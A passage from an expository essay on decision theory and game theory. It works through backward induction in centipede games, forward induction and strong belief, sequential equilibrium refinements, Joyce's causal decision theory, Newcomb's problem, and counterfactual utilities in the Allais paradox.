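Suppose Ann foresees Bob's doubts. She continues at move 1, Bob continues at move 2, and she stops at move 3 with a payoff of 3. Both players were rational throughout. At the start, each was certain that the other was rational, each was certain that the other was certain, and so on. Bob's only mistake was to expect Ann to stop at move 1. Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, also concludes, using a formal logic, that the players' common belief in rationality before the game does not imply backward induction, even if that belief is true. He needs a further condition, which he calls "forward belief", to derive backward induction.

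This doesn't refute Aumann, because his theorem is about knowledge, which can't be false, not beliefs that players might have to give up. But Aumann and Stalnaker disagreed even when both spoke of knowledge. Halpern recounts in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that, at a conference round table in 1998, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of *substantive rationality* implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. They were apparently using the same definitions, and Halpern argues that both were right.

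A player is substantively rational if, for every turn in the tree, she would be rational at that turn if she were to have it. In his analysis, published in 2001, Halpern locates the difference in how the two men interpreted this "if". We can see it in a game with three moves:

| Move | Player | Payoff to each player if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 |
| 3 | Ann | 0 |
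| Nobody stops | – | 3 |

By backward induction, both players always continue and get 3. But suppose Ann stops at move 1, Bob would stop at move 2, Ann would continue at move 3, and all of this is common knowledge. Ann is rational at move 1, because she knows that continuing would get her only 1. She would also be rational at move 3, because continuing there would get her 3 instead of 0.

Bob knows that Ann would continue at move 3. If we judge his choice at move 2 by what he knows now, he would be wrong to stop, since continuing would get him 3. This is how Aumann interprets the "if", so on his reading Bob isn't substantively rational and the example doesn't meet the condition of his theorem. Stalnaker asks what Bob would believe if Ann had actually continued at move 1. Her move would have surprised him, and he might no longer be sure what she would do next. If he then thought there was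 less than a 1/3 chance that she would continue at move 3, he would be right to stop. On this interpretation, it is common knowledge that everyone is substantively rational, and the game still ends at move 1.

So Aumann's theorem needs the assumption that a surprise wouldn't change what a player expects from that point on. If we add this assumption to Stalnaker's model, backward induction follows again. Stalnaker seems right about what the "if" means, because Bob would have to choose with the beliefs he had at the time. But that doesn't make Aumann's assumption unreasonable, since people who make one odd move often behave normally afterwards.

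*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) also reveals this assumption. It shows that, in a model like Aumann's, backward induction requires each player to know that the players are rational at later turns, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. So Bob can regard Ann's first move as a blunder, as long as he expects no more blunders.

Bob could also keep believing that Ann is rational and change his belief about what she wants. Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, assumes that players always believe their opponents are carrying out optimal strategies, and that after a surprise they revise their beliefs about their opponents' preferences as little as possible. In the centipede game, Bob might conclude that Ann would rather the game end at move 2 than at move 1. That would explain why she continued at move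 1 but give him no reason to expect her to continue at move 3, so he would stop.

### A game of entry

Ann's unexpected move may also tell Bob something about her plans. Suppose that she can stay out, in which case both get 2, or enter. If she enters, each of them chooses red or blue without seeing what the other chooses. Both want to match, but Ann would rather match on red and Bob on blue. Ann's payoff comes first:

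| Ann's plan | Bob would choose red | Bob would choose blue |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter and choose red | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Enter and choose blue | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Bob is certain that Ann will stay out, and then she enters. His prior gave her entry probability zero, so his belief about what she will choose next is a separate part of his conditional probability system. Let *q* be the probability he now gives to her choosing red. Choosing red is worth *q* to him and choosing blue is worth 3(1 − *q*), so he should choose red if *q* is above 3/4.

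If Bob still thinks Ann is rational, he can work out her plan. Entering and choosing blue would give her at most 1, and she has just turned down a certain 2. She must therefore be aiming for 3, so *q* is 1 and Bob chooses red. If Ann foresees this, she enters and gets her 3. If Bob also works through her reasoning in advance, he expects her to enter, and her move no longer surprises him. Looking for the purpose behind an unexpected move in this way is called *forward induction*.

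But Bob may think that Ann entered by mistake. He was certain that she meant to stay out, and he may also have thought that she would choose blue if they ever had to choose a colour. If he still expects her to choose blue, *q* is 0 and he chooses blue. If Ann foresees this, she can get at most 1 by entering, so she stays out. Bob doesn't have to think her foolish, because once she has entered, blue is her best choice if she expects him to choose blue. It would only be foolish to plan from the start to enter and choose blue.

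Ann's choice therefore depends on how she expects Bob to interpret her entry. She should enter if she thinks he would choose red with probability above 2/3, and otherwise stay out. If she stays out, Bob never acts on his interpretation, even though her expectation of it may be why she stayed out. An observer who sees her stay out can infer that, if she is rational, she gave red a probability of at most 2/3, but can't tell whether she was right about Bob.

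### Strong belief

Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that common certainty of rationality at the start of the game is compatible with Ann staying out because Bob would choose blue. To predict what Bob would do if she entered, we also need to know whether he would still believe she is rational.

For this they define *strong belief*. A player strongly believes a claim E if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain after every observation that doesn't contradict it. If μ is her conditional probability system and *h* stands for the moves made so far, the condition is

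μ(E|h) = 1 for every h that is compatible with E.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi compare a strongly believed claim to a working hypothesis, and note that Stalnaker independently proposed a similar notion. In the entry game, Ann can be rational and still enter, since she may be aiming for a payoff of 3. So if Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he must still believe it when she enters, and he chooses red.

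Someone can strongly believe a claim without strongly believing everything it implies, which is impossible with ordinary certainty. Suppose Bob strongly believes the combined claim that Ann is rational *and* that she expects him to choose blue. The combined claim implies that she stays out, so her entry refutes it, and Bob may then believe anything, even that she is irrational. He can therefore strongly believe the combined claim without strongly believing that Ann is rational. Nor can he strongly believe each part separately. Her entry is compatible with each part on its own, so he would have to keep believing both after she enters, when they can't both be true.

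Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe what players believe about each other's strong beliefs by building up levels of sophistication. At level 0 a player is rational. At level 1 she is rational and strongly believes that the others are rational. At level 2 she also strongly believes that the others are at level 1, and so on. If a player makes a move that is incompatible with a high level, the others attribute to her the highest level that still fits her behavior. Battigalli had earlier called this the *best-rationalization principle*. Players who meet the conditions for every level satisfy *rationality and common strong belief in rationality*.

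In the entry game, rationality excludes the plan to enter and choose blue. If Bob is at level 1, he would therefore choose red, and if Ann is at level 2, she predicts this and enters. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, in general, the strategies compatible with all the levels are exactly those that survive *extensive-form rationalizability*, a procedure David Pearce proposed in 1984. Each round of the procedure removes strategies that are not optimal for any beliefs that meet the requirements of the earlier rounds.

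They also derive the backward-induction outcome for games of perfect information in which no player is indifferent between two endings. In the centipede game, Bob would be surprised if Ann continued at move 1, but he could still think her rational. She may have expected him to continue at move 2 and planned to stop at move 3 for a payoff of 3. Bob would conclude that she had misjudged him, and he would stop at move 2. Ann can foresee this, so she stops at move 1.

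Stalnaker's objection doesn't apply here, because Battigalli and Siniscalchi specify how players revise their beliefs. But what players would do after a surprise need not match backward induction, even though the outcome does. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show this with another four-move game, which they take from the economist Philip Reny:

| Move | Player | Ann's payoff if the game stops here | Bob's payoff |
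|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Bob | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | – | 4 | 0 |

Backward induction predicts that each player would stop at every turn. Suppose Ann continues at move 1 anyway. She has given up 3, and if she plans to stop at move 3 she can get at most 2. Only the 4 she would get if nobody stopped could justify her move. So if Bob still believes that she is rational, he must think that she expects him to make a mistake at move 4. He should then continue at move 2, expect her to continue at move 3, and stop at move 4, which gives him 3 instead of the 2 he would get by stopping at move 2. Ann can foresee that this would leave her with 0, so she stops at move 1. Backward induction and this argument both predict that Ann takes her 3 immediately. They disagree only about what Bob would have done if she had continued, so watching players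 who behave as predicted can't show which is right.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe the assumptions of best rationalization as rather strong, and they don't claim it is the right way to respond to surprises. Finding a clever plan behind every odd move takes great confidence in the other player's intelligence. In the entry game, it also takes some confidence that the move was deliberate.

The result also depends on what the players take for granted. Suppose the convention that Bob would choose blue is so firm that nobody can imagine Ann expecting anything else. A rational Ann would then stay out. If she entered, Bob would have to conclude that she was irrational, so strong belief would no longer restrict what he believed, and he could choose blue. In this case, staying out is compatible with rationality and common strong belief in rationality.

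Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this by using a model that contains every possible system of conditional beliefs about the other players, including beliefs about their beliefs. They had shown how to construct such a model in 1999. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) instead work out what players could do in all models, including those that leave some beliefs out. The answer is equivalent to an existing concept, *directed rationalizability*. So to predict what Ann will do, an observer has to know about local conventions as well as how clever the players are.

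### Ruling nothing out

Someone who is certain of another player's rationality may take risks that a more careful person would avoid. Aviad Heifetz and colleagues proposed *prudent rationalizability* in 2021 for more careful players. In *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, De Vito (2025) shows what such players would have to believe. He allows conditional probabilities to be infinitesimal, so a player can be practically certain of something without ruling anything out.

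De Vito's version of strong belief, *c-strong belief*, applies to claims about which strategies the other players are using. A player c-strongly believes such a claim E if, after every history *h* compatible with E, the ratio

μ(not-E|h) / μ(s|h)

is zero or infinitesimal for each of the others' strategies *s* that fits both E and *h*. Each way for E to be true is thus infinitely more likely than all the ways for it to be false put together. Players still credit each other with the highest level of sophistication that fits what they have seen, but being cautious is now part of even the lowest level.

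De Vito proves that the surviving strategies are those left after we repeatedly remove *weakly dominated* strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative (possibly a random mixture of strategies) is at least as good whatever the other players do and sometimes better. This makes no difference in the entry game. We first remove Ann's plan to enter and choose blue. Red is then at least as good for Bob as blue, and better if Ann enters, so we remove Bob's blue, and Ann then enters.

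In other games caution can reverse what Bob infers from a surprise. Here is an example with made-up payoffs, in which Ann can again stay out or enter:

| Ann's plan | Bob would choose left | Bob would choose middle | Bob would choose right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter and choose up | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Enter and choose down | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, −1 |

If Bob is rational, he will never choose right, because left is always better. If Ann is certain that he won't choose right, entering and choosing up is as good for her as staying out, so she might do either. Entering and choosing down would make sense only if she expected him to choose right. So under best rationalization without caution, if Ann enters, Bob expects her to choose up, which fits with her believing that he is rational, and he chooses left.

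A cautious Ann would never enter and choose up, because she could gain nothing by it and would lose if Bob chose right after all. She would enter only in the hope of getting 3, so Bob should expect down and choose middle. Prudent rationalizability predicts that Ann stays out, whereas extensive-form rationalizability also allows her to enter. De Vito explains that when a move can't be both cautious and sophisticated, the other players assume under prudent rationalizability that it was cautious.

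### Optimal under every reasonable explanation

Bob may not know how to explain Ann's move. In an *equilibrium*, each player's strategy is optimal given the strategies of the others. *Sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982, also requires each strategy to be optimal at every turn, including turns that nobody expects. The theorist therefore has to specify what players believe at those turns, and often has a lot of freedom in choosing these beliefs. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) objects that the beliefs can be largely arbitrary. A player's response may be optimal only because the theorist chose one explanation of the surprise over others that are just as good.

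In an *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, a strategy must be optimal under every belief that fits a minimal explanation. An explanation is a set of departures from the players' strategies that would account for what has happened. It is minimal if every departure in it is needed. Milchtaich proves that we get the same equilibria if we require a strategy to be optimal under all the beliefs that sequential equilibrium allows. He also shows that minimal explanations never imply that someone will depart from their strategy again later, which other explanations sometimes do.

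He illustrates the difference with a dollar hidden in one of two boxes (here left and right), each equally likely. Ann knows where it is, but only Bob may open a box, and he may open only one. She offers to tell him for a price, and he can either pay or refuse and guess.

Many prices are possible if we can choose Bob's beliefs freely. Suppose that Ann always asks for 20 cents. Why not 30? Bob might believe that any other price means that the dollar is in the left box. If she asked for 30 cents, he would refuse and open the left box, and she would get nothing. This belief supports the price of 20 cents, and similar beliefs support any price from 0 to 50 cents. (Technically, these are perfect Bayesian equilibria, which are close relatives of sequential equilibria.)

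But if Ann asks for 30 cents, Bob could just as reasonably think that the dollar is in the right box. Paying would get him 70 cents wherever the dollar is. Refusing and opening one box would get him nothing if he chose wrong, and tossing a coin to choose a box would get him 50 cents on average. No way of refusing is at least as good as paying under both beliefs, so we can't rule out that he would pay, and Ann has no good reason to stick to 20 cents. If she asks for more than 50 cents, though, he can do better by tossing a coin, wherever the dollar is. Milchtaich concludes that 50 cents is the only payoff for Ann that this approach supports.

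Bob's response to 30 cents is still undetermined. If he were sure which box held the dollar, he should refuse and open that box, so no single response is best for both left and right. Some games therefore have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Milchtaich solves this by predicting a set of strategies instead of a single strategy for each player. The set can leave some responses to surprises unspecified and still give a definite prediction of what will happen, such as Ann's price.

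In the entry game, the simplest explanation of Ann's entry under Milchtaich's approach is that she slipped. If her strategy is to stay out but choose blue if she enters, that one slip explains why the players are choosing colours. Bob need not suppose that she will depart from her strategy again, so he must expect blue. Ann staying out is therefore an agnostic sequential equilibrium, and so is Ann entering with both choosing red. Milchtaich finds the same in a similar game, and accepts that the simplest explanation is not always the most convincing. He considers preferring explanations in which nobody uses a strategy that is certain to be worse than another. Bob would then expect red, and Ann could no longer stay out in equilibrium.

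A restriction like this can also create agnostic equilibria. In the *beer-quiche game*, Ann is either weak or strong, and only she knows which. She chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and Bob sees her choice and decides whether to challenge her to a duel. He wants to fight her only if she is weak, and he initially thinks she is probably strong. Avoiding a duel is worth 2 to Ann, and having her favourite breakfast (quiche if she is weak, beer if she is strong) is worth 1.

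Suppose Ann has beer whether she is weak or strong, because Bob would challenge her if she had quiche. This isn't an agnostic sequential equilibrium, since Bob might think that a strong Ann had ordered quiche, in which case he shouldn't challenge her. But a strong Ann gets 3 from beer without a duel, and the most she could get from quiche is 2. If Bob assumes that she wouldn't order something that could only make her worse off, he will conclude from quiche that she is weak, and he is right to challenge her. So excluding the unreasonable belief that a strong Ann ordered quiche makes this an agnostic equilibrium.

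In another sequential equilibrium, Ann has quiche whether she is weak or strong, because Bob would challenge her if she had beer. The same assumption rules this equilibrium out. A weak Ann gets 3 in it and could get at most 2 from beer, so if Ann has beer, Bob should conclude that she is strong. He then wouldn't challenge her, so a strong Ann would switch to beer.

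## One theory for learned facts and counterfactual suppositions (1999–2017)

Each theory so far covers only one of the commuter's two questions. In Jeffrey's theory, she can rank "it rains tomorrow" without describing the rest of the day, but she can't rank a strike if she gives it probability zero. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel covered disbelieved events, but went back to ranking acts that assign a consequence to every state.

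The philosopher James Joyce brought the two approaches together in a 1999 book on causal decision theory. Its chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* also deals with a limitation of Jeffrey's theory unrelated to probability zero. Jeffrey values every claim as news, so how bad a strike is depends on everything the commuter would infer from hearing of one, including things the strike didn't cause. But a union leader deciding whether to call a strike needs to know what difference it would make.

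### Learning that there is a strike and supposing that there were one

The commuter who thinks a strike quite possible gives probability 0.3 to rain with trains, 0.1 to rain with a strike, 0.5 to a dry day with trains and 0.1 to a dry day with a strike. If she learns that there is a strike, her probability of rain rises from 0.4 to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, because she thinks that strikes and rain tend to go together. But if she considers what tomorrow would be like if the drivers were to strike, her probability of rain should stay at 0.4, since a strike wouldn't change the weather.

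*Imaging*, a method that David Lewis described in 1976, gives the second answer. It moves the probability of each world to the nearest world in which the supposition is true, meaning the one that would have been actual. Ordinary conditioning instead discards the worlds in which the supposition is false and scales up the others in proportion. Under imaging, the 0.3 for rain with trains moves to rain with a strike, and the 0.5 for a dry day with trains moves to a dry strike. She values a rainy strike at 0 and a dry one at 2. After learning of a strike, her prospects are worth 1, but if there were a strike, they would be worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

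Imaging also works if she assigns probability zero to a strike, because it moves probability to the strike worlds from the worlds without a strike. (If several strike worlds are equally near, we can divide the probability among them.) But her present probabilities don't determine which worlds are nearest, so we have to record this separately.

Joyce covers both methods with what he calls a *supposition function*, P(X ‖ C), the probability of X on the supposition that C. It must meet three conditions:

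- For any fixed C, it is an ordinary probability measure.
- P(C ‖ C) = 1.
- P(X ‖ C) is at least P(X and C).

The last condition requires that supposing C never lower the probability of any way in which C may already be true. Conditioning satisfies it because dividing by P(C) can't make a probability smaller, and imaging does because worlds where C is true keep their probability and may gain more.

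These conditions don't include the chain rule, and imaging violates it. The commuter's probability of rain if there were a strike is 0.4, and her probability of a strike is 0.2. Their product is 0.08, but her probability of a rainy strike is 0.1. Adding a condition that enforces the chain rule gives what Joyce calls a Rényi–Popper measure, which is the conditional probability system that game theorists use for surprises. For causal suppositions, we can instead require that X supposing C is more likely than Y supposing D whenever she finds "if C were true, X would be true" more likely than "if D were true, Y would be true".

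Predicting another player can require both kinds of supposition. In the entry game, Ann may be certain that she will stay out and still wonder what would happen if she entered. She should suppose her entry causally, because entering would not change what Bob now thinks of her. But within that supposition, Bob *learns* that she has entered and revises his beliefs.

### Newcomb's problem

The choice between the two methods matters most when an act is evidence for something it can't affect. In *Newcomb's problem*, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. He is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice she makes. Suppose that she gives each choice probability 1/2 and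 cares only about the money.

| What happens | Money | Now | Learns she takes one | Supposes she took one | Learns she takes both | Supposes she took both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one, full | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes one, empty | $0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, full | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, empty | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
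| Average | | | $990,000 | $500,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by conditioning on it and recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by a causal supposition such as imaging and recommends taking both. On that evaluation, taking both is better by $1,000 however likely the agent thinks it is that the closed box is full. Joyce holds that all value is news value and that the two theories differ only about the beliefs an agent should adopt when she evaluates an act.

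He also thinks that evidential decision theorists need his theorem, because Jeffrey's formula can't assign a value to acts that an agent is certain she won't perform. Jeffrey responded by distinguishing her desires before she decided from her desires afterwards, but this doesn't let her compare the acts she has rejected.

A Rényi–Popper measure lets an agent evaluate an act she is certain she will not perform. Suppose she has irrevocably decided to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and is now 99 per cent sure that the closed box is empty. She can still judge that learning she would take only the closed box would be excellent news, because she would then expect $990,000 rather than $11,000. But she now estimates that taking only that box would have given her just 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. So she can regard the rejected act as much better news and also think that it would have left her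 $1,000 poorer.

### Joyce's theorem

Two earlier theorems for causal decision theory had relied on acts nobody could perform. Allan Gibbard based his 1984 theorem on Savage's theory, which requires constant acts. Brad Armendt based his 1986 theorem on Peter Fishburn's theory of conditional utility, which requires what Joyce calls *mitigators*, acts that could make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace. Joyce's theorem starts from Bolker's, which requires neither constant acts nor mitigators.

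Joyce takes two rankings as basic. One compares how likely X is supposing C with how likely Y is supposing D. The other compares how much the agent would like X supposing C with how much she would like Y supposing D. If these rankings satisfy his seven axioms, exactly one supposition function P fits them, together with a value function V that is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit:

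V(X ‖ C) = Σ P(W and X ‖ C) · u(W) / P(X ‖ C),

where the sum runs over outcomes W that settle everything she cares about. The utility function u is the same under every supposition, because Joyce assumes that supposing something affects what we want only by affecting what we believe.

The other commuter is certain that there will be no strike, but thinks that if there were one, the buses would run with probability 2/3. Supposing a strike, she again values waiting at 4 and walking at 3. She disbelieves "There is a strike and I wait", which is a partial description because it leaves open whether a bus will come. Neither Savage's theory nor Jeffrey's could give this description a value.

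The proof first treats each supposition separately. Three axioms require that the agent's beliefs and preferences under each supposition are rational in the usual way, that she is certain of what she supposes, and that supposing something she is already certain of changes nothing. Bolker's theorem, with Joyce's added comparisons of probability, then gives unique probabilities and a scale of value for each supposition.

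Joyce has to combine these scales, which is fairly easy for probabilities. He divides the possibilities under C into *n* equally likely parts, and does the same under D. A part under C must be as likely as a part under D, since otherwise one set of parts would add up to more than certainty. By making *n* larger, he can match any probability under C with one under D.

Values are harder, because each scale has its own zero and unit, like thermometers with different markings. To convert between two thermometers we need two temperatures that we can identify on both, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Joyce looks for two pairs of prospects between which the agent is indifferent across suppositions. Suppose that on the scale for strikes a bus has value 40, walking 25 and no bus 10, while on the scale for ordinary days a delayed train has value 6 and a cancelled one 0. The commuter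 is indifferent between a bus supposing a strike and a delayed train supposing none, and also between no bus supposing a strike and a cancelled train supposing none. We multiply values on the strike scale by

(6 − 0) / (40 − 10) = 0.2

and then subtract 2, so that 40 becomes 6 and 10 becomes 0. Walking becomes 0.2 × 25 − 2 = 3.

A further axiom ensures that two such matches are enough. For example, she might compare "a bus or no bus" supposing a strike with "a delayed or cancelled train" supposing none. If the better outcomes match and so do the worse ones, she should prefer the prospect in which the better outcome has the larger share of the probability. The axiom requires this preference to agree with her separate ranking of how likely things are. Joyce then extends the common scale from one supposition to the next through a chain of overlapping scales. He assumes that such a chain connects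 any two suppositions, because he thinks exceptions would be very odd.

The axioms exclude infinitesimal probabilities, so the disbelieved strike doesn't break ties in the commuter's present preferences, whereas in lexicographic theories it does. An observer therefore can't learn from her choices on ordinary days what she would prefer in a strike. The same is true in Myerson's theory, which has a separate ranking for each event.

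### Can anyone compare across suppositions?

Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, credits Joyce with persuading him of causal decision theory but rejects this way of measuring values. In his view, comparing taking a bus, supposing there is a strike, with taking a delayed train, supposing there isn't, requires judging from two standpoints at once, which nobody can do. We can compare values across suppositions once we have at least rough numbers for them, but then we can't derive the numbers from the comparisons.

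He also measures conditional desirability differently. For evidential suppositions he uses

V(B given A) = V(A and B) − V(A).

The commuter who thinks a strike possible values rain at 3 and a rainy strike at 0. By Bradley's measure, a strike given rain is worth −3 to her, and rain given rain is worth 0, because once she has supposed that it rains, rain adds nothing good or bad. Joyce's measure gives a strike given rain the value of a rainy strike, 0, and rain given rain the value of rain, 3.

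Bradley thinks choosing doesn't require comparisons across suppositions anyway. He discusses Joyce's example of someone choosing between birding and surfing with a friend, who might bring either binoculars or a wetsuit. From her current point of view, she can judge how good each of the four combinations would be. She needs suppositions only to work out how likely the friend is to bring each item.

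This seems right about how people deliberate, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know how the commuter values outcomes she disbelieves, since Jeffrey's ranking doesn't include them. The obvious method is to ask her whether she would rather catch a bus in a strike or a delayed train on an ordinary day, and most people could answer. Bradley's objection is more convincing when the descriptions are less complete, because the commuter would then have to average over different possibilities for each description.

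### Adding what might have been to Jeffrey's algebra

Jeffrey had hoped to include counterfactual claims in his theory but, by his own account, never found a way. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015; in print 2017) proposed a solution.

They describe a possibility by a list of worlds instead of a single world. The first is the actual world, and each of the others is the world that would be actual on some supposition. If the only supposition is a strike, a possibility is a pair such as (dry day with trains, strike with buses). "It is dry" is true in every pair whose first world is dry. "If there were a strike, the buses would run" is true in every pair whose second world is a strike with buses. Sets of pairs combine with "and", "or" and "not" just as sets of worlds do, so Bolker's theorem applies if the algebra is complete and atomless. Probabilities and utilities belong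 to whole lists, and the desirability of a claim is still an average over the ways it could be true.

The commuter who is certain that there will be no strike gives probability zero to every pair whose *first* world contains one. But the commuter can still give probability 2/3 to "if there were a strike, the buses would run", because this conditional is also true in some pairs whose first world has no strike.

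An observer may even be able to discover this from her ranking. Suppose she gives rain probability 0.3, values a rainy day at 8 and a dry one at 10, thinks the weather has no bearing on the buses, and doesn't care what the buses would do in a strike that won't happen. Then "it is dry, or it rains and the buses would run in a strike" is worth (7 + 1.6)/0.9 = 9.56, while "it is dry, or it rains and the buses would *not* run in a strike" is worth (7 + 0.8)/0.8 = 9.75. Her preference for the second shows that she thinks the buses would probably run in a strike.

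It doesn't show what she would do, because that also depends on how much she would mind walking or waiting in an actual strike, and Bradley and Stefánsson, like Bolker, assign no value to claims with probability zero.

### Nothing, when I could have had £2,400 for sure

Bradley and Stefánsson's main purpose was to account for people who care about what might have happened. Their first case is a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets and chooses first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4:

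| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No utilities for the amounts of money can explain both preferences. Since tickets 35–100 pay the same within each pair, the first preference requires

u(0) + 33u(2,500) < 34u(2,400),

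and the second requires the opposite. The preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the shared column shouldn't matter.

But someone who takes L1 and draws ticket 1 has nothing when she could have had £2,400 for sure, and she may mind this more than simply winning nothing. If she takes L3 and gets nothing, she would probably have got nothing from L4 as well. Bradley and Stefánsson represent the worse outcome as a combination of a fact (she took a risk and won nothing) and a counterfactual (if she had chosen differently, she would have been guaranteed a prize).

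Suppose each £100 is worth 1 and winning nothing is worth 0, but winning nothing when a guaranteed alternative was available is worth −20. Then L1 is worth 0.33 × 25 + 0.66 × 24 − 0.01 × 20 = 23.89, which is less than the 24 of L2. L3 is worth 0.33 × 25 = 8.25, which is more than the 0.34 × 24 = 8.16 of L4. Preferring L2 to L1 and L3 to L4 therefore maximises desirability.

The same method explains why many people would rather toss a coin than simply give a kidney to one of two equally needy patients, Ann and Bob. If all that matters is who gets the kidney, the value of the toss is an average of the values of "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", so it can't be higher than both. But Bob getting the kidney can be better if Ann would have got it had the coin landed the other way than if he would have got it either way. Earlier writers had relabelled the outcomes as fair or regrettable, whereas Bradley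 and Stefánsson derive the difference from the structure of the lottery.

### What expected utility adds

Bradley and Stefánsson then ask what it would take to get from their theory back to standard expected utility. They assume *centring*, which means that if a supposition is in fact true, the world it picks out is the actual one. They prove that desirability is then an expected utility exactly when two further conditions hold:

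- *Prospect actualism*: once we know what actually happens, it doesn't matter what would have happened otherwise.
- *Fact–counterfact independence*: what actually happens is no evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

People who feel regret or care about fair chances violate the condition about value. A defender of expected utility can include the regret in the description of an outcome, but Bradley and Stefánsson point out that this doesn't ensure that the condition about belief holds.

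They reject that condition with an example in which a prize is in one of two boxes. If you open one and find it empty, you can be sure you would have won by opening the other. For the same reason, the claims "if I opened the left box, I would win" and "if I opened the right box, I would win" aren't independent. Each has probability 1/2, so if they were independent, both would be true with probability 1/4, but they can't both be true. Expected utility in their sense requires independence in this case too.

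Savage can partly answer this objection by using the prize's possible locations as his states. Opening the left box is then an ordinary act that wins in one state and loses in the other. In the example, the suppositions are the agent's own acts. The example is therefore a good objection to requiring independence for every way of dividing up the possibilities, as Bradley and Stefánsson's definition does, but a weaker objection to Savage, who needs only one suitable division. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that restricting the requirement in this way still wouldn't make Savage's theory apply to people like those in Allais's example, for whom the value of what happens depends on what might have happened.

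### Mongin and Baccelli's objections

Mongin and Baccelli agree that rational people needn't maximise expected utility, but they don't think Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is the way to show it. One of their objections is that Bolker's theorem usually allows many pairs of probabilities and desirabilities for the same ranking, whereas the formula for expected utility isn't preserved when we switch pairs.

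Suppose the commuter who thinks a strike possible ranks the conditional prospect "if it rains, the trains run, and if it's dry, there is a strike" level with "rain or a strike". With her original numbers, "rain or a strike" is worth 2.8, and the prospect's expected utility is also 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. The alternative numbers from the earlier table fit her ranking of ordinary propositions equally well, but with them the prospect's expected utility is 0.332 × 4.55 + 0.668 × 2.56 = 3.22, while "rain or a strike" is worth 3.41. So her ranking fits expected utility with one set of numbers and not with the other, and we can't tell from the ranking which set is hers.

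Joyce's extra comparisons of probability would remove the ambiguity. Mongin and Baccelli note that Bradley says in his 2017 book, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, that he will draw on this version of the theorem, but they wonder whether he would accept taking some beliefs as given, which it requires.

Mongin and Baccelli also object to redescribing outcomes to reconcile expected utility with the Allais paradox. If we add regret to the outcome of ticket 1 in L1, the two choices no longer conflict, but only because L1 and L3 no longer have the same outcome for that ticket. The new description doesn't predict that people will choose L2 and L3. They would rather keep the original outcomes and change how the theory evaluates them, as existing theories of regret and disappointment do.

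They also doubt that the regret should differ between the two choices. Their argument uses a two-stage version of Allais's lotteries, which we can adapt to the tickets. Suppose the agent first learns only whether her ticket is among the first 34. If it is, L1 and L3 both offer her 33 chances in 34 of £2,500, while L2 and L4 both offer £2,400 for certain. It is then unclear why losing should feel worse after choosing L1 than after choosing L3. If ticket 1 is worth −20 in both cases, L3 falls from 8.25 to 8.05, below L4, and the explanation of the paradox fails.

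She must therefore mind having given up a guarantee that existed before the draw, not just having drawn a ticket that would have won in the other lottery. Some people may feel this way, but Bradley and Stefánsson's theory doesn't imply that they will. Bradley still distinguishes outcomes by what would have happened if the uncertainty had turned out differently, and cites Allais's paradox as evidence that people care about this difference.

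### Incoherent choices and missing alternatives

Statisticians have recently had a similar dispute over utilities that depend on what would have happened under another treatment. For example, a doctor who wants above all to do no harm may count a death her drug caused as worse than a death it failed to prevent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil objected in 2025 that such utilities can lead to nonsensical recommendations and violate the usual axioms. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply to them in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*.

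Gelman and Mikhaeil's example is Russian roulette with two guns, one of which kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Surviving when the other gun would have killed you counts 1 if you chose the more dangerous gun and 1/2 if you chose the safer one. If the guns are independent, choosing the more dangerous one scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and choosing the safer one scores 1/2 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so you should choose the more dangerous gun.

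Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a different example. A judge can release a defendant before trial, with a 5/6 chance that he won't be rearrested, or impose cash bail, which raises that chance to 6/7. A judge who cares more about avoiding the harms of state coercion than about gaining its benefits might reasonably choose release. The utility function's absurdity in the gun example therefore doesn't show that it is incoherent.

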